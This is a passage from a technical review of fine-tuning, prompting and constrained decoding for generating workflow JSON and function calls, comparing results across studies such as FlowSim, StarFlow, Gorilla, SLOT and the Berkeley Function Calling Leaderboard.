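One example is a request to find a user's incidents whenever that user becomes inactive and assign them to the user's manager. A simplified reference tree has five nodes: a root, the trigger, the lookup, the loop and, inside the loop, the update. A model that omits the loop produces a four-node tree that needs one insertion. If every edit counts as 1, that tree scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, although the workflow no longer goes through the incidents one by one. Under the same weighting, a tree with the right shape but every label wrong still scores 0.5. ServiceNow weights errors in steps more heavily than errors in inputs, so its actual scores differ somewhat, but a FlowSim of 70 out of 100 does not mean that 70% of the workflows would work.

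Marquez Ayala and colleagues list further limitations of FlowSim. It compares each output with a single reference, although a request can have several good solutions. It requires exact matches for text inputs, so a sensible email subject in different words counts as an error. It also ignores basic rules, such as that an ELSE needs an IF. *StarFlow* proposes scoring the result of running the workflow instead. *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows* (2026) develops a more detailed distance measure that separates errors in steps, fields and connections, but notes that similarity can't replace running the workflow when credentials, live data or service versions matter.

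To check FlowSim, domain experts rated 30 generated workflows from 0 to 10. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the FlowSim scores (0.76 to 0.83, depending on the measure). But all 30 workflows came from the fine-tuned model, so the check doesn't show whether FlowSim is biased towards either fine-tuned or prompted models. Exact matching may favour a model that has learned the company's usual wording.

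### How large the lead was, and where it came from

The fine-tuned model beat the strongest prompted models on complete workflows, by 7.2% on 108 requests from expert users and by 12.4% on 1,072 workflows from ten unseen customer deployments. The untuned model of the same size did poorly on both sets, so fine-tuning made a large difference to the small model. But Marquez Ayala and colleagues did not report invented names separately, so neither study gives a rate for them before and after fine-tuning.

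The lead was larger on the ten unseen deployments, even though these came from businesses, such as banks and retailers, whose steps and tables differed from those in training. This may be because the deployments otherwise resembled the training data more than the expert requests did. As in training, the researchers took complete workflows already in use and had people write a request for each. The experts instead asked for drafts, as real users would, and every model did worse on those. The deployments therefore tested the models on new names, but the style of request and the platform's rules were familiar.

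All the models had retrieval, so better access to names does not explain the lead. To see how much imperfect lists mattered, the researchers repeated the outline test on the expert requests, this time with every required step in the list.

| Model | Normal retrieval | All required steps listed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6 | 74.4 |
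| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 70.2 |

When the models were given complete lists of steps, the fine-tuned model's lead over the best prompted model fell from 6.9 to 4.1 points. Part of its lead therefore came from performing better when the retriever missed a step, probably by recalling common steps. All the models still made many errors with complete lists, so most of the errors came from how they chose and arranged the steps.

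Another part of the advantage came from learning what the company's users leave unsaid. "Lookup incident tasks and close them" implies a loop and an update step without mentioning either. On requests like this, the fine-tuned model scored 65.1, against 58.5 for GPT-4o and 57.6 for Gemini. The training set contained many such examples because the annotators' instructions had asked for them. On requests involving company-specific features such as the service catalogue, the fine-tuned model averaged 66.8, against 61.6 for Gemini and 54.6 for GPT-4o. A longer prompt could explain some of these conventions, but the researchers suspect that examples teach them more efficiently.

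### Loops, parallel branches and broken structure

On the expert requests, prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash produced fewer workflows that broke the platform's structure rules than the fine-tuned model did. GPT-4o broke a rule in 17.3% of its workflows and Llama in 12%, so this strength was specific to Gemini rather than common to large models. When the researchers gave a score of zero to every workflow that broke a rule, GPT-4o dropped well behind Gemini, but the fine-tuned model kept its overall lead.

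Gemini also scored higher on requests that needed control logic:

| Feature | Requests | Fine-tuned model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop over records | 22 | 64.1 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Parallel branches | 10 | 56.0 | 65.7 | 55.1 |
| Error handling (try/catch) | 5 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 50.4 |

With only five or ten requests in a group, the scores could easily change with a different sample. Still, the 2024 study found the same weakness in a different fine-tuned model, which sometimes left out IF, TRY or FOREACH. In one case the request began "Try to look up all records", and the model wrote the lookup without the error handling that should have surrounded it.

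In 2025 the fine-tuned model often left out a step that another step depended on. It wrote a loop without first looking up the records, or a parallel block with only one branch. Marquez Ayala and colleagues describe control logic as common in their training data, so rarity alone doesn't explain the problem. A possible reason is that the rules for loops and parallel blocks link separate parts of the output, but the training loss gives no extra weight to a missing lookup, even though the omission makes the loop useless. A program could detect a loop with no records or a parallel block with one branch, and developers could use it to repair outputs and find gaps in the training set.

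### When the workflow comes from another platform

*StarFlow* offers a harder test of transfer. Bechard and colleagues trained models to convert images of workflow diagrams into ServiceNow's JSON format. The images included computer drawings, screenshots and photographs of hand-drawn sketches. The training set had 18,881 images, and no workflow appeared in both training and test data.

This study did measure models before and after fine-tuning. For Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the overlap with the expected components from 0.280 to 0.934. GPT-4o scored 0.317, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best prompted model, scored 0.329. Unlike in the 2025 text comparison, none of the models received a list of names, so the prompted models had to produce identifiers without any way to look them up. For a step that creates a user in Microsoft's directory service, a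 plausible name is `create_user`, but ServiceNow uses `create_a_user`. The fine-tuned models could reproduce such names because their training data contained them. The size of the gap therefore reflects missing information more than skill at building workflows.

The researchers also converted 60 screenshots from an older workflow platform to the same JSON format. All models did badly on these. The two fine-tuned models tested scored between 0.18 and 0.24 on FlowSim, while GPT-4o and Gemini scored between 0.26 and 0.29. On the version of FlowSim that includes step inputs, one of the fine-tuned models, Pixtral 12B, fell from 0.266 before fine-tuning to 0.180 after it. The low scores are partly due to the test, because a workflow from one platform may have no exact equivalent on another, and several translations may be acceptable. Even so, the large advantage from fine-tuning disappeared on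 diagrams from a system outside the training data.

### Comparisons from 2026

No study published by early December 2026 appears to repeat ServiceNow's comparison with current models. The closest is *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2026), which describes a workflow product with thousands of connected services. The product's output is code in a small programming language rather than JSON. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 68,000 pairs of requests and workflows. Experts had curated about 22,000 of these. For the other 46,000 or so, the team sampled workflows in actual use and had GPT-4 write the requests.

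On 1,000 test requests, the best fine-tuned versions scored 0.72 for similarity to the expected sequence of actions, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4 with five retrieved examples. The compiler rejected 1.4% to 1.9% of outputs from versions trained with retrieved examples, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4. These rejections include both form errors and invented operations. The differences are small and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results give little reason to expect fine-tuned versions to produce better output than a current model. The difference in speed was much larger, with a median response time of 1.3 seconds after fine-tuning and 13 seconds for GPT-4.

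Nair and colleagues also tested a service absent from the training data. On 12 requests meant for it, the fine-tuned model's similarity score was only 0.06, yet the compiler accepted every output. The model was writing valid workflows with the wrong actions, as ServiceNow's model did when it fell back on familiar steps. Some of these workflows may still have done the job with a competing service, because the aim was partly to make the model prefer the missing one.

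Adding 12 training examples for the service raised the score only to 0.07. The team then had GPT-4o rephrase the requests to make 64 examples, and gave each one function names, similar examples and a description of the steps. This raised the score to 0.53 without harming performance on other services. A tag in the request that identified the service raised it to 0.65, although the compiler now rejected one of the 12 outputs. This fits the pattern that models are slow to start learning rare names in training, but the team changed several things at once and tested very few requests.

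Other studies from 2026 test newer prompted models without comparing them with fine-tuned ones. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models write JSON workflows for Dify and Coze, two platforms for building applications around language models. The prompt documented all 20 available types of step, so the models didn't need retrieval. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed the format and consistency checks for 80.2% of instructions, and its workflows gave satisfactory results in 60.2% of test cases. GPT-5.2 reached 67.5% and 47.4%. Five attempts with automatic repair raised its rate of satisfactory results by about 6 points. Even with complete documentation, the models connected steps that can't be connected or used variables before any step had produced them. Qwen-3-8B, which is similar in size to the models in the fine-tuning studies, gave satisfactory results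 in only 6.6% of cases.

Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, tested six prompted models on 29 automation requests for an IBM product. When a model wrote the whole workflow at once, between 31.5% and 82.8% of attempts were structurally valid, meaning, among other things, that they used real action blocks with the right types of input. A redesigned system had the models write the variables first, then the main steps, then the steps inside loops and conditions. It also added more reference material and a simple repair program. Validity rose to between 74.1% and 97.8%.

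Many valid workflows still failed to do what the user wanted. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each workflow satisfied the request, and the best success rate was 55.2%. gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest rate of valid workflows, satisfied only 6.9% of requests. It often wrote a workflow containing only a comment saying that the required actions were unavailable. The schema allows comments, so these workflows passed validation, and a training set filtered by schema validity alone would have included them.

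Running and repairing workflows can raise success rates much further. *CHATDIFY* (Fan and Ma, 2026) describes a system that plans a Dify workflow, fills in its settings from a knowledge base, checks it, runs it in a test environment and revises it up to three times. On 100 tasks, Qwen-3.7 succeeded 43% of the time with a single direct prompt, 71% with the planning and knowledge base but no checks, and 96% with the full system. Average token use per task rose from 24,000 to 256,000. The 96% rate is probably too high, because the model that wrote the workflows also judged whether they met the request, and the system revised each workflow in response to those judgments.

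Fine-tuning a small model on a poor training set may work less well than using execution errors to repair its output. *EvoFlux* (Bhandari, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters that wrote JSON plans for calling 250 online tools. The untuned models produced executable plans for about 3% of 43 unseen tasks, or roughly one task. Supervised fine-tuning on 177 examples gave no improvement, and one fine-tuned model produced almost no executable plans. Using execution errors to repair the plans, without changing the weights, raised the success rate to 17–24%.

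The training set in *EvoFlux* was less than a tenth the size of ServiceNow's, and its examples came from an automated search whose results varied in quality. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the models had learned common templates but not the dependencies that make a plan run. They did not test larger training sets, and they leave repairing a fine-tuned model's output for future work.

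## Producing valid JSON by prompting, constrained decoding or fine-tuning

ServiceNow's fine-tuned models all wrote valid JSON, but developers can usually get valid JSON with less effort by rewording the prompt, repairing the output with a program, or using constrained decoding. Formatting errors alone are therefore rarely a good reason to fine-tune. Training is easier to justify if it also improves what the model puts in the fields.

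### Fixing the format with an instruction

Models often produce invalid output for a trivial reason. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve maths problems and return a JSON object with a `reasoning` field and an `answer` field. Their main measure, output accuracy, counts a response only if the answer is right and the whole response parses as JSON with both fields. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o both scored 0% because they wrapped every object in a markdown code fence, the backticks that mark a block of code. Their answers were correct 88.4% and 95.7% of the time, respectively.

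The researchers built a system called AloLab that revises the prompt automatically. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the target model's responses, looks for recurring failures and rewrites the instructions. Each run makes three revisions and keeps the prompt that does best on validation problems. For Gemma, the first revision included an instruction to output only the raw JSON object, with no code blocks. This raised output accuracy from 0% to about 80% on the validation problems. The prompts from five runs averaged 87.4% on the test set, and GPT-4o reached 95.2% with the same process.

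These scores nearly match the shares of correct answers inside the original fenced responses, so a few lines of code that strip the fence would probably have worked about as well.

Rewriting the prompt helped more on MATH, a harder set of problems. The original prompt suggested writing fractions and roots in LaTeX notation, which uses backslashes. Backslashes have a special meaning in JSON, so only 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses parsed, and output accuracy was 8.5%. AloLab replaced LaTeX with plain forms such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`. In the run the paper describes, 77.9% of responses then parsed and output accuracy rose to 39.0%.

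Automatic revision is not always reliable. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the five GSM8K runs brought no improvement, and backslashes left two of the five MATH runs near zero. For Llama on GSM8K, mean output accuracy was 61% when the older Claude 3 Haiku wrote the revisions and 84% when Sonnet wrote them.

### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine keeps track of where the output stands in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next. Suppose the grammar requires an object with one field, `table`, whose value must be `incident`, `problem` or `user`. If we ignore spaces and treat each item as a single token, the steps are:

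| Output so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` |
| `{` | `"table"` |
| `{"table"` | `:` |
| `{"table":` | `"incident"`, `"problem"` or `"user"` |
| `{"table":"incident"` | `}` |
| `{"table":"incident"}` | the end-of-output token |

At each step the model calculates its usual probabilities. The engine sets the probability of every token that isn't allowed to zero (masking) and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising). For an allowed token t, the new probability is

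p′(t) = p(t) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Gemma could not have started with a code fence here, because the only token allowed at the start is `{`.

The effect on names is easiest to see with the four candidates from the earlier training example.

| Candidate | Status | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `incident` | correct | 40% | 80% |
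| `incident_ticket` | invented | 30% | 0% |
| `ticket` | invented | 20% | 0% |
| `problem` | real, but wrong here | 10% | 20% |

The grammar lists the real tables, so the model can't invent one, and the total error rate falls from 60% to 20%. But the chance of choosing the wrong real table, a meaning error, doubles. The grammar has no information about which table the request needs. If its list is out of date and lacks the new `badge_request` table, the model can't write that name. And if the schema only requires `table` to be a string, the model can still invent a name.

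Masking one token at a time can also distort the choice between valid names. Suppose the only valid names are `incident` and `problem`. Without a grammar, a model writes `problem` 40% of the time and starts with `incident` 60% of the time, but in nine out of ten of those cases it adds `_ticket`, which makes the name invalid. It therefore writes the valid name `incident` only 6% of the time. Token-by-token masking blocks `_ticket` after the model has already chosen `incident`, so `incident` ends up with 60%. Rescaling the probabilities of complete valid names would instead give `problem` 87%. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax*, sampling exactly from that rescaled distribution is impractical, so researchers have developed several approximations.

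Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished output if the engine handles the schema correctly. A response cut off by the token limit will still lack its closing brace.

### Why AloLab's constrained runs did badly

Galeone and colleagues also tested constrained decoding on GSM8K, with poor results.

| Output accuracy | Simple JSON prompt | Grammar only | Grammar and maths prompt | AloLab |
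|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

However, neither constrained setup described the JSON format in the prompt, so the grammar forced the models into a format they had not been asked to produce. Lee and colleagues excluded this setup from their own experiments because it produces incoherent output. In the grammar-only runs, 52.4% of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates. The comparison is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt even when a grammar enforces it, but it provides little evidence about constrained decoding used properly.

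The constrained runs also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as runs with no system prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than a factor of two with the same serving software, vLLM, so the slowdown probably depends on the version and setup.

### Whether format requirements harm reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a fixed format. Later studies differ on how large this effect is and whether the prompt or the decoder causes it.

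Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of constrained decoding. They gave six open-weight models maths, science and logic problems and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for the format in the prompt, without constrained decoding, lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Adding constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present with the prompt alone. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format.

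*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found a much larger loss for the same Haiku model. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% with free-form reasoning to 52.5% with JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON template, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

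The two results for Haiku conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues used maths problems of mixed difficulty, whereas Fan used only the hardest level and a long template with fields for known values, approach and verified steps. Haiku also ran out of tokens on many responses, which Fan considers the main cause of its drop. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost 28 points even with enough tokens to finish every answer. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed each of the four models' accuracy by at most 4 points. Fan also cites a 2026 causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

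Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself is harmless. If the prompt and the reasoning so far stay fixed and the grammar allows the right answer, the probability of that answer becomes

P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where each Z is the share of probability on allowed tokens at one step. No Z exceeds 1, so the result is never lower than the original P(answer). In tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that also narrowed the possible answers. For example, in a task that asks for the last letters of four names, the grammar allowed only answers of exactly four letters.

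The proof covers the final answer after fixed reasoning, so it doesn't apply when the grammar also shapes the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that models could do worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and formatted the answer afterwards. They also cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a grammar limits what a model can compute if it allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning.

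*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is harder to fit with this view. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar calls. Every call was valid both with a prompt alone and with the schema enforced, but enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures with the schema enforced, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for a 180-minute one.

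Ray does not identify the cause. The engine may have fixed details that JSON leaves open, such as field order, and so blocked the way the model would normally write a correct call. This would break the proof's assumption that the grammar allows the right answer in the form the model writes it. On a separate set of simple reasoning tasks, enforcing a schema lowered the accuracy of two small Qwen models but raised that of SmolLM2, which often produced invalid JSON without enforcement.

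Constrained decoding can also sharply reduce accuracy in larger models. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on generating records such as orders and invoices. Constrained decoding raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

*FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model carry out a task with software tools and then record the steps as a workflow. In a small test of function calling, Qwen3-8B failed under all four strategies for organising the work when JSON mode was on, but succeeded under three of them when it was off. Liu and colleagues suggest that JSON mode suppressed the reasoning that the model normally writes between function calls, so they turned it off and used a program to extract JSON from mixed text, with retries.

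This result is weak evidence because it appears to rest on a single test case. The researchers also report that the model often wrote malformed or incomplete JSON in JSON mode, which a working JSON mode should largely prevent. The serving software or a token limit may therefore have contributed to the failures.

Despite their disagreements, most of these studies support letting the model reason first and enforcing the format only on the final answer. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In Ray's small test of four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Lee and colleagues found that a hidden reasoning stage before the formatted output also recovered most of the loss. Enforcing a format should therefore reduce accuracy less for models that reason before they answer,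 and less on help-desk requests that need little reasoning.

### Built-in structured output modes

Companies that sell access to models offer settings that enforce an output format, but these differ in what they enforce. OpenAI's JSON mode, as Fan describes it, requires valid JSON but no particular schema, so it would accept an object without the `set` field. OpenAI's structured outputs, which Lee and colleagues list among the tools with built-in constrained decoding, also enforce a schema. Forced function calling makes the model return the arguments of a chosen function.

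Fan compared several of these options on hard maths problems with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% |
| JSON mode | 51% |
| Long JSON template in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function calling | 10% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Forced function calling did worst because the model wrote only the arguments and had no space to reason. GPT-4o-mini is an old model with no hidden reasoning stage, so newer models may do much better. Putting a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field in the schema, or adding a separate reasoning step, is still a sensible precaution.

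Support for constrained decoding also varies by format. Lee and colleagues could enforce only JSON on the Anthropic and xAI models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano supported other grammars, but enforcing XML cut its maths accuracy by 59 points, while enforcing JSON did not reduce it.

### Fine-tuning a small model to do the formatting

Another approach is to leave the main model unchanged and train a second, smaller model to format its answers. *SLOT* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon Web Services, fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to turn free text into JSON. Each prompt contains a text and a schema, and the correct output is a JSON object that follows the schema and is faithful to the text. The same formatter can be used with many models.

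The training set had about 177,000 examples. Roughly 51,000 came from public datasets about general facts, restaurants and biographies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 126,000. The team filtered the generated examples with a format check and then with a language model that judged whether the text supported each field.

Wang and colleagues used two measures. *Schema accuracy* is the share of responses that are valid JSON with exactly the required keys and value types. *Content similarity* uses a model to score how close each value is in meaning to the reference value under the same key. It penalises missing fields, extra fields and swapped values, such as an output that gave "The Rice Boat" as the name of a coffee shop and "Giraffe" as the place nearby, when the reverse was correct.

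The table shows averages over five test sets. XGrammar is a constrained decoding engine.

| Model and method | Schema accuracy | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, XGrammar | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, XGrammar | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned, XGrammar | 99.5% | 94.0% |
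| Llama 3.2 1B, XGrammar | 93.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned, XGrammar | 96.2% | 89.6% |

The prompt-only scores probably understate what the models could do. The whole response had to be valid JSON, so a code fence or an introductory sentence would count as a failure, as it did for Gemma. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.1% on schema accuracy with a prompt alone and 99.3% with XGrammar, so it probably could write JSON.

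Constrained decoding therefore fixed most form errors without training. Fine-tuning mainly improved content, by almost 14 points for Mistral when the versions with and without fine-tuning both used XGrammar. Some of this gain came from learning the conventions of particular datasets. In one example about a record album, the reference gives the category as `MusicalWork`, a label that appears in neither the text nor the schema. A model can learn such labels by training on that dataset but otherwise has to guess them.

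Results on the two test sets absent from training, which cover tables and software bug reports, support this explanation. The fine-tuned Mistral with XGrammar scored 98.0% and 89.7% on them for content similarity, close to the 97.4% and 91.0% scored by the untuned Llama 3.3 70B with XGrammar. The small model's overall lead therefore came entirely from the three datasets it had trained on. The untuned Mistral with XGrammar did much worse on the unseen sets, at 87.9% and 70.2%. Fine-tuning thus made a 7-billion-parameter model about as good at this task as an untuned model ten times larger, which could save a lot of money at high volume.

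The choice of engine also mattered. On the bug reports, which have deeply nested schemas, adding XGrammar to the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B raised schema accuracy from 52% to 81%. Adding Outlines instead lowered it to 15%. Wang and colleagues report that Outlines timed out on complex schemas.

A model fine-tuned on too few kinds of schema can do badly on new ones. Without a grammar engine, Mistral fine-tuned only on the public datasets had a schema accuracy of at least 99.6% on the three familiar test sets but only 11.8% and 20.7% on the two unseen ones, even though every prompt included the required schema. Training only on the more varied generated examples instead raised these two figures to 98.8% and 88.1%.

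## Calling functions and software interfaces

A function call contains a function's name and a value for each of its arguments. The format is simple, so most of the remaining errors come from calling a function that does not exist, calling the wrong one, or making a call when no available function fits the request. In 2023, researchers could still train a model to recall function names from its weights. Current systems usually describe the available functions in the prompt, so fine-tuning has to teach the model to choose from a list it has never seen and to make no call when none of the functions fits.

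### Gorilla and its catalogue of known calls

For *Gorilla*, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to write calls that load machine-learning models from three online catalogues. For each of the 1,645 calls, GPT-4 used the documentation to write ten requests, under instructions not to mention the call's name.

One call from the catalogue looks like this:

```python
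torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

To score an output, a program parses it into a syntax tree, with `torch.hub.load` at the root and the arguments as branches. The program then looks for a catalogue entry with the same root and required arguments. It ignores `pretrained=True`, which is optional. An output is correct if it matches the reference entry, wrong if it matches a different one, and invented if it matches none.

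Without any documentation in the prompt, the results were:

| Catalogue | GPT-4, invented | GPT-4, wrong real call | Gorilla, invented | Gorilla, wrong real call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchHub | 36.6% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 33.9% |
| HuggingFace | 37.2% | 43.0% | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| TensorFlow Hub | 78.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |

Gorilla invented far fewer calls than GPT-4, but on TorchHub it more often chose a real call that was marked wrong. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since more than 40 available models can classify an image and the checker accepts only one. The HuggingFace rows are not quite comparable, because the checker required an exact match from Gorilla but only the right subject area from the prompted models.

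The untuned LLaMA-7B was scored as inventing 98% to 100% of its calls. The three outcomes always add up to 100%, so an answer with no recognisable call apparently counts as an invention too. LLaMA-7B had no training in following instructions and may often have written no call, so we can't tell from these figures how many invented names fine-tuning removed.

The comparison with GPT-4 also favours Gorilla, because Gorilla's training and test sets probably share most of their calls. The TorchHub percentages are consistent with a test set of 186 requests, about two for each of TorchHub's 95 calls, which would leave around eight per call for training. GPT-4 had to produce the same names from whatever its pre-2023 training data contained about these catalogues.

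Giving GPT-4 access to the documentation removed most of the difference on TorchHub. With one retrieved entry in the prompt, its rate of invented calls fell to 1.1%, or two requests, and its accuracy rose to 59.1%, the same as Gorilla's without retrieval. Retrieval helped less elsewhere, leaving the rate of invented calls at 11.2% on HuggingFace and 31.5% on TensorFlow Hub. When the prompt contained the correct TensorFlow Hub entry, GPT-4's calls still matched no entry in 38% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may therefore have been writing these calls in a form that the checker did not recognise.

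Gorilla's advantage also depended on the kind of request. Patil and colleagues tested requests with a condition attached, such as an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on a standard test. Without retrieval, Gorilla invented calls for 19.7% of these requests, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4, but it met the accuracy condition more often (47.9% versus 43.7%). Gorilla's training had covered the names but probably not requests of this kind.

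### What Gorilla did with the wrong documentation

Patil and colleagues also trained a second version of Gorilla with the correct documentation in every training prompt. They then tested both versions with two retrievers, each of which returned a single entry. BM25 matches keywords, and GPT-Index uses an OpenAI model. On TensorFlow Hub, the results were:

| Documentation in the test prompt | Trained without documentation | Trained with correct documentation |
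|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% correct, 5.4% invented | 0% correct, 100% invented |
| Chosen by BM25 | 34.3% correct, 20.4% invented | 41.9% correct, 2.8% invented |
| Chosen by GPT-Index | 52.4% correct, 19.7% invented | 65.0% correct, 2.3% invented |
| Always correct | 82.9% correct, 13.3% invented | 94.2% correct, 1.9% invented |

The version trained with documentation learned to copy the entry in its prompt, because that entry had always been the right one during training. It almost never invented a call when the prompt contained an entry, but when BM25 retrieved the wrong entry it usually copied that, and 55.3% of its calls were real but wrong. The version trained without documentation did worse with a retriever than without one, because a wrong entry could override a name it would otherwise have recalled.

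Copying also let Gorilla follow changes in the catalogue. In two examples from the paper, the documentation switched to a newer model or a different repository, and Gorilla's call changed to match. The paper gives no success rate for such changes.

### Functions described in the prompt

The same research group later built the standard test for function calling, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt includes descriptions of the functions the model may use. Experts wrote the "non-live" questions, and users contributed the "live" ones. Some questions need one call and others need several. In the irrelevance category, none of the functions offered fit the request, so the model should make no call. Other tests run over several turns of conversation.

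Models rarely invent function names, because the prompt lists them. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found 464 calls to nonexistent functions in logs of 4,388 multi-turn conversations with six models. That is roughly 2% of calls if the models made about as many as the reference solutions, which average 5.7 per conversation.

Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, tested how training data affects a model's performance on this benchmark. They suspected that existing datasets repeat the same few argument values and phrasings. For example, most currency arguments in ToolACE, a widely used synthetic dataset, are US dollars. Their method picks a function and fills in its arguments, then asks a language model to write several requests that would lead to that call. It discards requests that don't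 match the call, keeps those that differ most from the existing ones, and uses the scores to revise its instructions for the next round.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,793 examples made this way, and separately on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. (A later section covers whether verifying the training calls matters, including tests on APIGen and a dataset called Firefly.) This table shows accuracy on the non-live questions:

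| Berkeley category | No fine-tuning | APIGen | ToolACE | Diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function offered, one call (Python) | 50.0% | 61.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Several functions offered, one call | 53.0% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| One function, several calls | 48.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Several functions, several calls | 34.5% | 83.5% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| No suitable function | 1.3% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
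| All | 38.3% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

The diverse set did best overall. All three sets seem to have improved the model greatly, but the untuned model's scores in the first column are suspiciously low. *GenesisFunc* reports 95.0%, 87.5% and 82.5% for the same untuned model in the second, third and fourth categories. The first two scores are higher than those of any of Greenstein and colleagues' fine-tuned models. The two studies probably used different prompts or programs to extract the calls. If so, much of the apparent gain came from teaching the model a call format that a better prompt could also have produced. The comparison between the three training sets is more reliable, because those models were tested the same way.

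### Transfer from one set of tools to another

Greenstein and colleagues also tested each model on the datasets it had not trained on, using a language model to judge the answers.

| Test set | Training set | All requests | Requests that need no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | Diverse set | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| APIGen | ToolACE | 69.0% | 28.5% |
| ToolACE | Diverse set | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| ToolACE | APIGen | 63.2% | 56.3% |
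| Diverse set | ToolACE | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| Diverse set | APIGen | 48.8% | 69.4% |

The model trained on the diverse set led by about 4 points in both of its tests. The study reports no scores for models on held-out examples from their own datasets, so it is unclear how much accuracy they lost on other datasets. Some drops were still large. For example, the ToolACE model correctly answered 77.5% of Berkeley's questions that required several calls to one function, but only 14.2% of the diverse set's requests for parallel calls.

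The models' ability to decline to call a function transferred especially badly. All three scored above 92% on Berkeley tests with no suitable function, but between 28.5% and 69.4% when requests in other datasets needed no call. The kinds of request differ, as the diverse set includes vague messages and requests that leave out a required detail, such as a flight booking with no destination. A model can learn to notice an unsuitable function without learning to notice a missing detail.

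*GenesisFunc* shows more clearly how function calling itself transfers, because it tested the same model before and after training. Its 1,000 training tools came from the Berkeley test set. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.7 points on Berkeley's non-live questions and 6.0 points on the live ones. Accuracy also rose on two benchmarks with other tools, by 9.2 points on API-Bank and 8.7 points on the ordinary requests in ACEBench. The gains therefore extended beyond familiar tool names, though the untuned model also had more room to improve on these two benchmarks.

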